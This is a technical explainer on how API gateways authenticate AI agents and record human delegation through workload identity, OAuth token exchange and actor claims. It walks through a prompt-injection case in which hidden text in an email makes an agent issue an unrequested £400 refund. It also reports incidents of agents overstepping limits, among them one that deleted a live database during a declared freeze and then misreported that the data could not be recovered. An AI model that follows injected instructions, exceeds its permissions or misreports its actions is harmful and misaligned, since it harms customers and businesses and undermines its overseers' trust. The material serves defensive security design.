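# Workload Identity and Human Authorisation at API Gateways for AI Agents

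## What an API gateway checks when an AI agent calls

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that one piece of software offers to others, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. An API gateway is the server in front of one or more APIs that checks each request before passing it on. Until recently, nearly all of these requests came from programs with a fixed job or from apps and web pages operated by a person. AI agents, a newer kind of caller, are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, here by calling APIs. They can send requests that no programmer wrote and no user asked for.

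A gateway can usually establish which software is calling, but the usual checks give very little evidence about whether a person authorized this particular action at this time. Practice is unsettled. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, wants to write guidelines for organizations that deploy agents, and the project is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

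### One request from start to finish

Maria, a clerk at an online shop, tells her agent to refund £40 on order 1183 because the customer's parcel arrived damaged.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next as a loop. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent program assembles a context, which is one long text containing Maria's instruction, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. It sends the context to the language model, which returns a choice of tool and the details to use with it, here the refund tool, order 1183 and £40. The agent program turns this into an API request, attaches its credentials and sends it. The gateway checks the request and passes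 it to the refund service, which moves the money and returns a result. The agent program adds that result to the context for the next round. The loop runs until the model's output or the program's logic ends it, and Maria reads that the refund has gone through.

The model holds no credentials in this design. Kasselman and colleagues require this because a model with access to a password or key might disclose it in response to a cleverly worded request. The agent program keeps the credentials and attaches them to each call the model chooses.

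### Authentication, authorization and delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming an entity's identity and authorization as determining what that identity may do. Maria authenticates herself when she signs in to the shop's systems, and the shop's rule that clerks may issue refunds authorizes her to issue them.

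Placing an agent between a person and a service introduces a third concept, delegation, which is the person's grant of authority to the agent, recorded so that both remain identifiable. South and colleagues want an outside service to be able to verify from such a record that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs.

Most current designs record delegation with OAuth, a standard whose vocabulary goes back to *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012). An authorization server authenticates users and clients (software that requests access) and issues access tokens. An access token is a credential stating what its holder may do at an API, usually for a limited time. A scope is a label in the token for a class of permitted operations, such as issuing refunds. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, an IETF draft revision of the standard, stresses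 that the client uses the token instead of the user's credentials. Its 2021 version gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site without giving the printing service a password.

In outline, the agent sent Maria's browser to the shop's authorization server at the start of her shift. She signed in on the server's own page and, when prompted there, agreed to let the agent issue refunds on her behalf. The server then sent the agent a code. The agent authenticated itself and exchanged the code for an access token.

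At nine in the morning, Maria agreed to a class of operations, before anyone had mentioned order 1183. Kasselman and colleagues note that access tokens typically work for many transactions and so carry more authority than any one of them needs. This is convenient, since Maria would otherwise go through the sign-in page for every refund, but it also causes most of the difficulty.

The example also makes the gateway's job easier than it often is, because Maria has not given the agent her own username and password. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share these credentials with agents, in which case a service may struggle to tell the agent from the person.

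### The gateway's checks, in order

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) sets out NIST's recommendations for handling incoming requests. A gateway is a natural place to check them because it is typically the only way for traffic to cross the boundary it protects.

An API gateway can first apply general defences that filter out malicious payloads and protect against floods of traffic. These work without identifying the caller, and they shield the authentication system behind them.

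The gateway then authenticates the identities behind the call. Chandramouli and Butcher count at least two in every API call, the software and its end user. The gateway verifies the software's workload identity, which is a cryptographically verifiable name for a running piece of software. For the user, it verifies the access token's signature and expiry time. Chandramouli and Butcher allow the end user to be a service account, an account that represents a system, so a request can pass the user check with no human behind it.

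Authorization also has two parts. The gateway checks whether this software may call the refund endpoint (the address of one API command) at all, and whether Maria may refund this order. It can delegate the second check to a separate authorization service and enforce that service's decision.

Validation comes last. The request has to match the API's published description, with every expected field present and of the right type. The description can also set ranges; one rule in the guidelines requires an amount field to be positive and less than 2 million. Chandramouli and Butcher put validation after the other two steps because error messages leak information. A caller who receives the error "name already taken" learns that another user has that name, so it is better to identify the caller first.

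Maria's refund request (request A) passes every check. The gateway logs it and routes it to the refund service, and the customer gets £40 back.

### A second request with the same credentials

The customer had also sent an email about the damage. It contains a line that Maria can't see because the text is white on a white background. The line is an instruction for any AI assistant reading the email to refund £400 to a specified account. After request A, the agent opens the email to draft a reply, and the full text goes into the context.

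Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. It works because the model receives the user's words and the material as one text, with no reliable mark of which parts carry authority. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a phishing email leads an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. CISA (2026), the centre's US counterpart, announced this joint guidance in May.

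So the model returns another refund call, this one for £400 to another account. The agent program attaches the same credentials as before and sends the call as request B. Keeping the credentials away from the model has prevented their theft, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only needed the agent to use them.

| Check | Request A (£40, order 1183) | Request B (£400, another account) |
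|---|---|---|
| Software has a valid identity | Yes | Yes |
| Access token is genuine and unexpired | Yes | Yes |
| Token's scope covers refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Maria may issue refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Fields are well formed and in range | Yes | Yes |
| Maria asked for this refund | Yes, but the gateway doesn't check | No, but the gateway doesn't check |

A sensible refund service sends money only to the card that paid, and never more than the price of the order. This rule would stop request B, and shops should have it where they can. The example assumes a shop that allows exceptions, say for customers whose old card has closed. Even without exceptions, the rule checks only the card and the amount, so it would not stop a £40 refund that Maria never asked for if it went to the right card for some other order.

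What happened to the agent fits an older security term, the confused deputy, which Chandramouli and Butcher define as a privileged party that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its authority for them. Here, the customer, who can't issue refunds, got the agent to issue one. The trade publication TechInformed, citing the joint guidance, notes that the audit logs may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's trusted identity, and that this can delay detection. A manager reading the shop's logs would see two refunds by Maria's agent, minutes apart, both apparently valid.

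An agent can go beyond what its user asked even when no attacker is involved. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) covered an incident in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list to do it. The user wanted the classes but had not explicitly approved that way of getting them, and the agent could not reverse the removal. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala recalls a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to documents and dashboards. Within seconds of a tester mentioning that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly.

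The gateway's handling of request B should not depend on detecting an attack, because an agent that exceeds its instructions could produce the same request in response to a harmless email.

### Four questions

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. It describes the service's problem as determining whether the calling agent is "permitted to perform this action" for the party it represents at the time of the request. Different parts of that question need different evidence.

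1. Which software is calling?
2. For whom is it calling?
3. To do what?
4. Did a person approve that action recently enough?

The first two answers are the same for requests A and B, since Maria's agent is calling on Maria's behalf in both. The third answer differs, and the gateway can see how because each request states its amount and destination. The token doesn't distinguish the two requests, because its scope covers refunds in general. The fourth answer is yes for A and no for B, but neither request contains any information that would help the gateway determine this.

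The fourth question is stricter than the field's usual checks. The software company 1Password has a similar list: who the agent is, who is behind it, whether it may do this now, and whether there will be proof afterwards. An agent with a valid refund token passes 1Password's third check for request B because it is currently allowed to issue refunds. South's word "permitted" allows the same reading. Requiring a person's approval of the action itself rules B out, but that is a demanding requirement, and a shop could reasonably accept less for many actions.

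### Why fixed programs and people at screens were easier

For years, nobody worried much about the fourth question, because when a person used a screen, the interface mostly answered it. South points out that traditional software takes structured input such as button clicks and form submissions, and that these amount to a "clear, auditable grant of intent." If Maria opens the refund page, types 40 and presses the button, the page's code sends one request for £40. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don’t care* (IAM is identity and access management) notes that an application always makes requests on the user's behalf. But a refund page's code leaves almost no room for variation in how a click becomes a request, so it was mostly fine to check at login that the person was Maria and trust the page after that, although malware on her computer could have sent requests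 in her name.

An agent takes instructions in ordinary language and, as South notes, from documents, images, recordings and forwarded email threads. It has to work out from these what the user wants and how much it is permitted to do. The gateway receives the request that results from this interpretation, but none of the material the agent interpreted.

Fixed programs were also easier to handle because people had settled what each program would do by the time they released it. Chandramouli and Butcher discuss a batch job that runs every night, with no person present, and touches the data of many users. They advise giving it a service account with suitable permissions of its own. This is reasonable because people decided what the job does when they wrote and tested it. Confirming that the caller is the nightly job is therefore near enough to confirming what it will ask for, so the identity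 check could stand in for approval.

That inference does not hold for agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* contrasts traditional software, which executes deterministic instructions, with agents that plan their own sequences of actions, and NIST warns that agents may unpredictably try several paths to a goal. Identical code sent requests A and B, and the program's identity was accurate both times.

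Attackers have long tricked ordinary programs with malicious input, and AWS lists the confused deputy among the traditional risks that carry over to agents. But an attacker who steers an agent with text can reach any operation the agent has credentials for, whereas what an attacker can reach through an ordinary program depends on the particular flaw a programmer left in.

AWS, which sells a gateway for agents, argues that the controls belong outside the model. Developers can instruct the model to ignore orders it finds in emails, but AWS says this can't be the main defence because prompt injection can override such instructions. Its gateway can inspect the individual parameters of a call, so it can block refunds above a fixed amount. To block a £400 refund that Maria is entitled to make but didn't ask for, a gateway would need some record of what she did ask for, and her morning sign-in produced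 only a general permission to issue refunds.

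## What workload identity proves

Of the four questions, "which software is calling?" has the best-developed answer, most of which comes from two sources. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of specifications for naming running software and issuing credentials to it. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is an IETF working group that is standardizing the same approach for more kinds of system. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as an independently addressable and executable piece of software, which may run as one copy or many. The program that runs Maria's agent is a workload.

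The WIMSE group's charter, reprinted in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, excludes personal identities from what the group will define. These credentials were therefore not designed to show that a person approved anything, though it is easy to mistake them for proof of approval.

### Getting an identity

Suppose the shop runs Maria's agent program on its own server. The program starts without a credential. A helper program on the same server collects facts about the new process and the machine and sends them to an identity server. If the facts satisfy the shop's policy, the identity server issues a credential, and the helper passes it to the agent program. Producing and checking these facts is called attestation. SPIRE is software that works this way, and it attests both the process and its host. The host matters because the facts about the process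 come from it, and a compromised host could invent them.

Attestation evidence may be a hardware-backed measurement of the software or just an operator's assertion. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice to each deployment and accept that a single signal is sometimes enough. Attestation proves that the process and its host had certain properties when the identity server issued the credential, and the organisation running the deployment decides which properties to check. At best, the gateway can infer that an unmodified copy of the agent program was running on a genuine machine. Attestation doesn't cover the emails the program opens afterwards, and it usually doesn't cover the language model, which often runs on another company's servers.

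Attestation is also optional. Salowey and colleagues list other ways to supply a credential, including configuring it directly when the workload is created. The gateway may not be able to tell which method the shop used. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) warns recipients not to infer from a credential alone that its key is stored in protected hardware or that anyone measured the software.

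The credential contains a name, for example spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent. Here, shop.example identifies the trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, and refund-agent names a workload within it. A SPIFFE name also counts as a WIMSE identifier. Each credential has exactly one identifier, to keep access rules and logs unambiguous, but that identifier can refer to a whole service, a workload or a single running copy. If the shop gives every clerk's agent the same name, the gateway can't use the name to tell Maria's copy from a colleague's. Anyone can type a name into a request, so the name proves nothing without a key to back it up.

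The program therefore also has a private key, which it keeps secret. The identity server signs the credential, which contains the matching public key, the name and an expiry time. Campbell and colleagues define two credential formats. The Workload Identity Certificate is mainly for securing connections, and the Workload Identity Token is for sending along with a request. Either one proves that the identity server assigned this key to this name.

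These credentials should last for hours, and the sample token in the draft lasts one hour. The lifetime matters because the design doesn't rely on cancelling credentials early. If the shop shuts an agent down at noon, someone who has copied its key can keep using the credential until it expires, unless the gateway also checks a list of cancelled credentials.

Many APIs accept a static API key instead, a fixed string that the caller sends with every request. It proves only that the caller has the string. Any server that handles the request may keep a copy, as may its log files, and anyone who finds a copy can use it from another machine. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. A private key is safer because the program uses it to compute signatures and never sends it.

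### Using it in a request

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and each side proves during the opening exchange that it controls its private key. If Maria's agent connects this way, the gateway can verify that the program at the other end controls the key for refund-agent. The proof covers the connection, so the agent can send both requests A and B over it with no further signature.

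The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to read and route the requests, so the agent's TLS connection ends there and the gateway opens a second one to the refund service. The refund service can authenticate the gateway, but it must rely on the gateway to identify the original sender. TLS also doesn't protect the request from changes made inside the gateway. Salowey and colleagues forbid a receiving service from assuming that the identity on the connection is the original caller's unless a protocol or policy establishes this. Likewise, if a load balancer in front of the gateway ends the TLS connection, the gateway doesn't receive the agent's certificate.

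A credential placed inside the request survives these breaks. The agent can use its certificate to connect to the gateway and include an identity token in the request for the refund service to check. Salowey and colleagues recommend logging both identities, since the program that opened the connection may not be the one that made the request.

An identity token alone doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone who intercepts the token can copy it. The sender also has to include something that only the holder of the private key could have produced. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies a small signed statement containing the address the request is for, an expiry time seconds or minutes away, a unique number and a hash of the identity token (a short fingerprint computed from it). The recipient checks the signature with the public key in the identity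 token, and preferably rejects any statement whose number it has already seen.

The proof token doesn't cover the body of the request, where an API would normally put a refund's amount and destination. An intermediary could change a £40 refund to £400 without invalidating the token. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that the token gives no protection against an actively malicious intermediary.

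The August 2026 revision moves the proof token into the request's Authorization header, which holds one credential and normally carries the OAuth access token. The March revision let a request carry both. An agent that uses a proof token must now convey Maria's authority in another header, for instance in a transaction token, which is short-lived and tied to one transaction.

*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes an alternative in which the sender uses HTTP message signatures to sign chosen parts of the request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, those parts include the type of operation, the target, the identity token and a hash of the body. If someone changes the amount in transit, the hash no longer matches the body.

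| Method | What the caller proves | Can the refund service check it behind a gateway? | Does it reveal a changed amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | It has the string | Yes, if the gateway forwards the string | No |
| Mutual TLS | It controls the key, for this connection | No | Only between the two ends of the connection |
| Identity token and proof token | It controls the key, for this address and a short time | Yes | No |
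| Identity token and HTTP message signature | It controls the key, for this request | Yes | Yes, if the signature covers the body's hash |

Most public APIs are not ready for workload identity. API Evangelist's *WIMSE* counted thirteen providers in its catalogue that declared mutual TLS as of August 2026, and describes workload identity as something used inside private networks. The certificates are mature, but among the implementers that Campbell and colleagues list, SPIFFE describes its identity token as beta, and the others describe theirs as alpha or research stage.

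### Why identity can't separate request A from request B

Suppose the shop implements workload identity well, with hardware-backed attestation, one-hour credentials and a signature on every request. The argument that these measures are not evidence of approval has three premises.

1. The credential and its proof show that someone used a key issued to an attested workload to make the request.
2. What an agent requests depends on the text it reads as well as on its code.
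3. The credential is the same whatever that text said.

It follows that the credential can't distinguish request A from request B.

Premise 1 is a generous reading of what the credential shows. If an attacker has copied the key or the shop has skipped attestation, the credential proves less, and the case for relying on it is weaker.

The two refund requests are the evidence for premise 2, since the same agent program made both and only the email came between them. The shop could extend attestation to the model if it ran the model itself and measured its files, but those measurements would also be identical for A and B.

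Salowey and colleagues note that credentials normally change more slowly than requests, so one credential would probably cover both refunds. Engineers could try to make premise 3 false by having the agent program fetch a new credential for each request, containing a hash of everything the model had read. The credentials would then differ, but to use the difference, the gateway would need the text itself and would have to identify which parts came from Maria. That would require it to evaluate content, with all the difficulty the model had. Kasselman and colleagues let a workload's operational state influence whether it gets a new credential, so the shop could cut off an agent that has started to misbehave. That might stop a later fraudulent refund, but probably not the first.

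Workload identity keeps out every caller that isn't one of the shop's own programs, which is a great deal of protection. But the credential doesn't show whether Maria wanted the refund.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

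The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and the system had no way to determine which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to an object that also carries the permission to use it. Customers could not then have directed output to the billing file, because they would have had to supply a capability for it that they didn't have.

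In request B the agent is in the compiler's position. It has permission to issue refunds, and the hidden line in the email supplies the destination. The compiler was easier to fix because its programmers knew which value came from the customer and could have written code to treat it differently. An agent's programmers can't do this so easily, because the model's refund call doesn't show which details came from Maria and which from the email.

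### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent with valid access deleted an application's live database, with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building the application with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and apologized.

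The platform had given Replit's agent access to the database. Stronger workload identity would have confirmed that the command came from that agent, which nobody disputed. Lemkin had put the prohibition in writing, but only in his conversation with the agent, which the database could not access. Among other changes, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is a sensible fix that reduces what the agent can reach. But if the agent still has permission to delete a database, the fix adds no way to check whether the owner agreed.

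### Three objections

People accept that deploying a nightly batch job is a human decision about what the job will do. An agent differs because a reviewer can predict less about its requests from the code. A reviewer could predict nearly everything about the nightly job's requests. For Maria's agent, a reviewer could predict that it would issue refunds, but not to whom or for how much. Both kinds of program can be affected by input. Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, yet it destroyed the billing file because of a customer's input.

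The shop can narrow this gap with ordinary code, placed between the model and the API, that can only build refunds of up to £50 to the card that paid. Attesting that code then provides evidence about the request, and request B can't occur. The model still chooses which order to refund. So the objection is right about whatever the fixed code settles, which can be a lot in a well-designed system, but not about the model's choices.

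A signed request proves more than a connection does. With a message signature on request B, the shop could show months later that its agent program had asked for £400 to go to that account, and that no intermediary had altered the figure. With mutual TLS alone, the shop would have to rely on the gateway's logs. But the agent program signs whatever call the model returns, so request B's signature is as valid as request A's. The signature is strong evidence of what the agent asked for, which is the third question, but it doesn't show that Maria agreed to it.

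The strongest objection is that some agents have nobody to ask. Suppose the shop runs an agent overnight to refund customers whose parcels the courier has marked as lost. Salowey and colleagues require systems to distinguish clearly between requests with no particular person behind them and delegated ones, for example by using separate workload identities or token scopes. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, such an agent authenticates with its own credentials and receives an access token on its own behalf. Checking whether a person recently approved each refund would be pointless, since the answer is always no. The right test is identity plus policy, because people decide in the policy which refunds the agent may issue, how large they can be and how many it can issue in a night.

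This doesn't carry over to Maria's agent, which claims to act for her. The shop may have allowed it larger refunds because a clerk would be there to decide on them. The overnight agent also isn't safe from hidden instructions. If it reads customers' emails, it can follow the same white text, and the policy only caps the loss. Separate identities help if code outside the model decides which one to use. If the model can choose, an attacker's text can steer it to the identity with more permissions.

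### Are agents workloads, or more like people?

Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a stack that runs from a WIMSE identifier at the bottom, through credentials, authentication, authorization and monitoring, to policy and compliance at the top. Each agent gets exactly one identifier. When it acts for a user, OAuth delegation records the user separately. Kasselman and colleagues propose no new protocols because they think people building agent systems keep reinventing existing parts, and that the results won't work together.

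The draft first appeared in March 2026 as a proposal from individuals. The WIMSE working group has since adopted it, and the IETF's record, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change. The draft is some way from a finished standard, and API Evangelist reports that no WIMSE document has become one yet.

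Unmitigated Risk's *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads* argues instead that human identity systems suit agents better than workload identity does. The essay compares an ordinary workload to a robot arm fixed to the floor, which should never reach for a bin outside its task. It compares an agent to a consultant whom the chief executive hires to improve efficiency, and who learns which rooms to visit as the work proceeds. Workload identity suits ordinary workloads because their operators know in advance which programs need to communicate. An agent investigating a fault may go from a status page to a chat channel to somebody's old notes, and nobody could list those sources beforehand without having already solved the problem. People have always worked this way, so human identity systems already have the concepts that agents need, such as delegation, consent, authority limited to one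 session, and stronger checks for riskier steps. Adding these to workload identity, the essay argues, would mean rebuilding human identity on a worse foundation.

The essay concedes that workload identity is a reasonable fit for agents with short, well-defined tasks, and it describes most current agents that way. It also accepts that attestation remains a prerequisite, since it isn't safe to delegate authority to a program that nobody can verify. Finally, it acknowledges that some older systems accept only a user's password, so their records show only the user, and it offers no solution.

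In practice the two designs look similar. AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues, puts delegation on top of workload credentials, and the essay puts it on top of attestation. They differ more over OAuth, which AIMS builds on but which the essay argues is too tied to clients that register in advance and to predefined permissions. AIMS also leaves out the step of turning an agent's broad task into a list of required permissions. The essay calls authorization based on goals the hardest unsolved problem in the area. It suggests that only another language model could judge whether an API call serves a goal, and that model would have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks.

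The essay is probably right that permissions fixed in advance won't be enough for open-ended tasks. But its claim that for agents "the delegation is the identity" would be a poor rule for a gateway, because the shop needs to know both that the caller is its own unaltered program and that the program is acting for Maria. Either can be true without the other. A thief with a copied key and token could present Maria's genuine delegation from a different program, and the shop's genuine agent could keep calling after Maria has withdrawn her permission. Choosing between the two models doesn't settle request B either, because a consultant with a valid badge can also act on a forged note.

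## How a token names the person an agent acts for

The gateway reads the access token to find out whom an agent is acting for. A token can represent the relationship between Maria and her agent as delegation or impersonation, and the shop's choice determines what its logs show after a refund like request B.

### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), the IETF standard for trading one token for another, defines impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates Maria has her rights within set limits, and the service can't tell it apart from her. If Maria delegates to the agent instead, it keeps its own identity.

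If the shop let its agents impersonate clerks, the log entry for request B would look as though Maria had sent the £400 herself, and an investigator would probably start by questioning her. With delegation, the entry would name both Maria and the agent. The shop could also set a lower refund limit for calls made through an agent, or block the agent while Maria carried on working.

Impersonation by token is still safer than sharing a password. Jones and colleagues point out that a token can restrict impersonation to certain scopes, a short period or even a single use. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do as Maria, but they don't help anyone work out afterwards whether she or the agent acted.

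### The consent screen

Maria's sign-in at the start of her shift was part of OAuth's authorization code flow, which has these steps in full:

1. The agent program sends Maria's browser to the shop's authorization server. The web address contains the program's client identifier, the scope it wants and the address to return to. It also contains a hash of a secret that the program has just generated and keeps to itself.
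2. The server asks Maria to sign in on its own page.
3. The server shows her a consent screen, with words such as "Refund Assistant wants to issue refunds on your behalf" and a button to allow or refuse.
4. Maria allows it. The server sends her browser back to the agent program with a one-time code that expires within minutes.
5. The program sends the code straight to the server, along with its own credentials and the secret. The server checks that the secret matches the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.

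It isn't safe to put a token in a web address, because addresses end up in browser histories and server logs. The address carries a code instead, and someone who finds the code in a history or log can't redeem it without the secret.

Maria makes a decision about the agent only at the consent screen, which shows her just the client's registered name and the scopes. Many servers skip the screen when the same person has agreed before, and a company can usually pre-approve its own applications for all its staff. A valid token received by a gateway therefore doesn't prove that anyone saw a consent screen that day.

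The screen may not identify the agent either. If the shop registers one client, Refund Assistant, and runs several agents behind it, Maria consents to the application without learning which agent will use her authority. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed adding a `requested_actor` parameter to the opening request to identify the specific agent, which would have to authenticate itself when the program redeemed the code. An API could also start the flow by challenging a call, so that Maria would see the consent screen when the agent first tried to issue a refund. That would bring her consent much closer to request A, but a token with the usual scope would also work for request B.

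### Trading the token for one that lists the agent

The code flow gives the agent program a token that identifies Maria and the client. To get one that also lists the agent as the actor, the program can use token exchange. It sends the authorization server a subject token representing Maria and an actor token representing the agent. The agent's workload credential can serve as the actor token. The server validates both and decides, under its own policy, whether to issue a combined token. If the program sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible and the new token will let the agent impersonate Maria.

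The program can also specify the services and scopes it wants. Jones and colleagues note that the request covers every scope at every service on the list, so it's easy to ask for too much. An agent that asks for "read" and "write" at the order service and the refund service is asking for four permissions, even if it only needs to read orders and write refunds. They also warn against letting clients skip authentication during an exchange, because anyone who stole a token could then exchange it for others.

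After the exchange, the decoded token for Maria's agent might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent" },
  "client_id": "refund-assistant",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common token format. Each line is a claim, and the authorization server identified by `iss` signs the whole set. The two long numbers are the time of issue (`iat`) and the expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token was issued at nine in the morning on 1 December 2026 and expires at ten.

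| Claim | Meaning | In this token |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | Maria |
| `act` (actor) | The party now using that authority | The refund agent |
| `client_id` | The registered client that requested the token | The Refund Assistant application |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The refund service |
| `scope` | The class of permitted operations | Issuing refunds |
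| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working | 10:00 |

A related claim, `may_act`, belongs in the token that the agent program submitted. Unlike `act`, which records a delegation that has taken place, `may_act` identifies a party allowed to become the actor for Maria. The authorization server can check this claim before agreeing to the exchange.

Maria takes no part in the exchange. The standard also doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if she cancels her original token to withdraw her permission, the agent's token may still work.

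### When one agent calls another

Agents often hand work to other agents. Suppose that Maria's refund agent passes the payment step to a payments agent. The payments agent takes the token it received, adds its own credential as the actor token and makes another exchange. The new token lists both agents, one inside the other:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/payments-agent",
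    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the first agent in the chain. Jones and colleagues say a service may base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

Under that rule, even if the shop stops trusting the refund agent after an incident, a gateway that follows the standard can't reject the payments agent's call on the grounds that the refund agent started it. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange instead. I still think the rule is defensible, because the service has no direct proof that the earlier agents took part.

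*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to make these chains consistent across organizations. The draft requires every actor entry to include an issuer as well as a name, because two companies may each have an agent called refund-agent. It also recommends labelling the kind of actor, such as `ai_agent` or `service`. Services that set rules by actor type are told to treat an unlabelled actor as unknown and preferably apply their stricter rules. The draft forbids treating `client_id` as the actor's name, even when a token has no `act` claim.

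McGuinness's draft lets a deployment apply its own policy to earlier actors, which could help the shop that distrusts its refund agent. But McGuinness acknowledges that a nested entry isn't independent proof, so the gateway has to trust that the latest issuer checked the chain and copied it accurately. Proving each step would require something more, such as a signed receipt from every hop, which McGuinness leaves to companion specifications. The draft also doesn't standardize who may act for whom, so each organization still has to decide whether a payments agent may use Maria's authority.

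Even a perfectly verified delegation chain for request B would list Maria and both agents but omit the customer who caused the request by hiding an instruction in an email. The chain records how authority passed from one party to the next, not where the instructions came from.

### Other organizations, and services behind the gateway

The shop's authorization server can't issue tokens for another company's API. If Maria's agent needs to claim for the damaged parcel through the courier's API, the courier has to issue the token and needs some reason to believe that the agent is acting for her.

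The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is an IETF draft for companies whose staff already sign in to outside services through their employer's login server. It is a narrower version of a general OAuth pattern for chaining identity across organizations. The agent program sends the shop's login server evidence of Maria's sign-in and asks for a grant addressed to the courier. The login server checks the shop's policy on which applications may use the courier's service for which staff, then signs a short-lived grant. The program presents the grant to the courier's authorization server, which already trusts the shop's login server to sign people in. The courier's server checks the grant and issues an access token for the courier's API.

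Maria doesn't need to see a consent screen for the courier. This appeals to companies, which usually want their administrators to decide which applications connect to each other. The courier's token then shows that Maria signed in and that the shop's policy allows this connection, but she may not know that the courier has an API.

Transaction tokens, defined in another IETF draft, are for calls behind the gateway. One refund might pass through an order service, a fraud check and a payment service. If the gateway forwarded Maria's access token to all of them, a compromised service could try to use it for other refunds. Instead, the gateway can use an internal service to exchange the access token for a short-lived token that covers only this transaction. That token identifies Maria and can include details such as the amount and destination. Each service checks the token and passes it on, and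 cannot change the details without invalidating the signature.

For request B, the transaction token would correctly list £400 and the other account, because those details came from the agent's request. A developer could easily mistake them for a record of what Maria approved. The token protects a request from changes made after it reaches the gateway, but request B was already wrong when it arrived.

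In an example from McGuinness that combines these pieces, Alice authorizes an AI agent to book a business trip. Her employer's authorization server issues a credential with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. The booking company's servers turn it into an access token and then into a transaction token for an internal booking tool, which becomes the new actor. Alice stays the subject throughout, and each organization reissues the token under its own control.

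Much of this is still in Internet drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Anyone can submit a draft, so an individual draft has less standing than one that a working group has adopted.

| Document | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Trading tokens, and the `act` and `may_act` claims | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| On-behalf-of-user draft | A consent request that identifies the agent | Individual draft, last revised in August 2025, now expired and archived |
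| Actor Profile | Consistent actor entries across kinds of token | Individual draft; the April 2026 version expired on 1 November 2026 |
| ID-JAG | Tokens for another organization's API | Adopted by the OAuth working group in 2025 |
| Transaction tokens | Tokens for one transaction behind the gateway | OAuth working group draft when McGuinness cited it in April 2026 |

A shop that uses only the published standard can already record Maria and her agent in one token. It will have to set its own conventions for whatever the standard doesn't cover, and those may not work with the courier's.

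### Why the token is still not approval

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that its caller is an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do. Maria's token meets all three requirements fairly well. The `act` claim identifies the agent, and the Actor Profile's label would mark it as an AI agent. The `sub` claim identifies Maria, and the scope covers refunds. South and colleagues also require a cryptographic link to the delegating person's digital identity, which can be an ordinary work account. They think the mechanism needn't differ much from the one people use to let a calendar application read their appointments.

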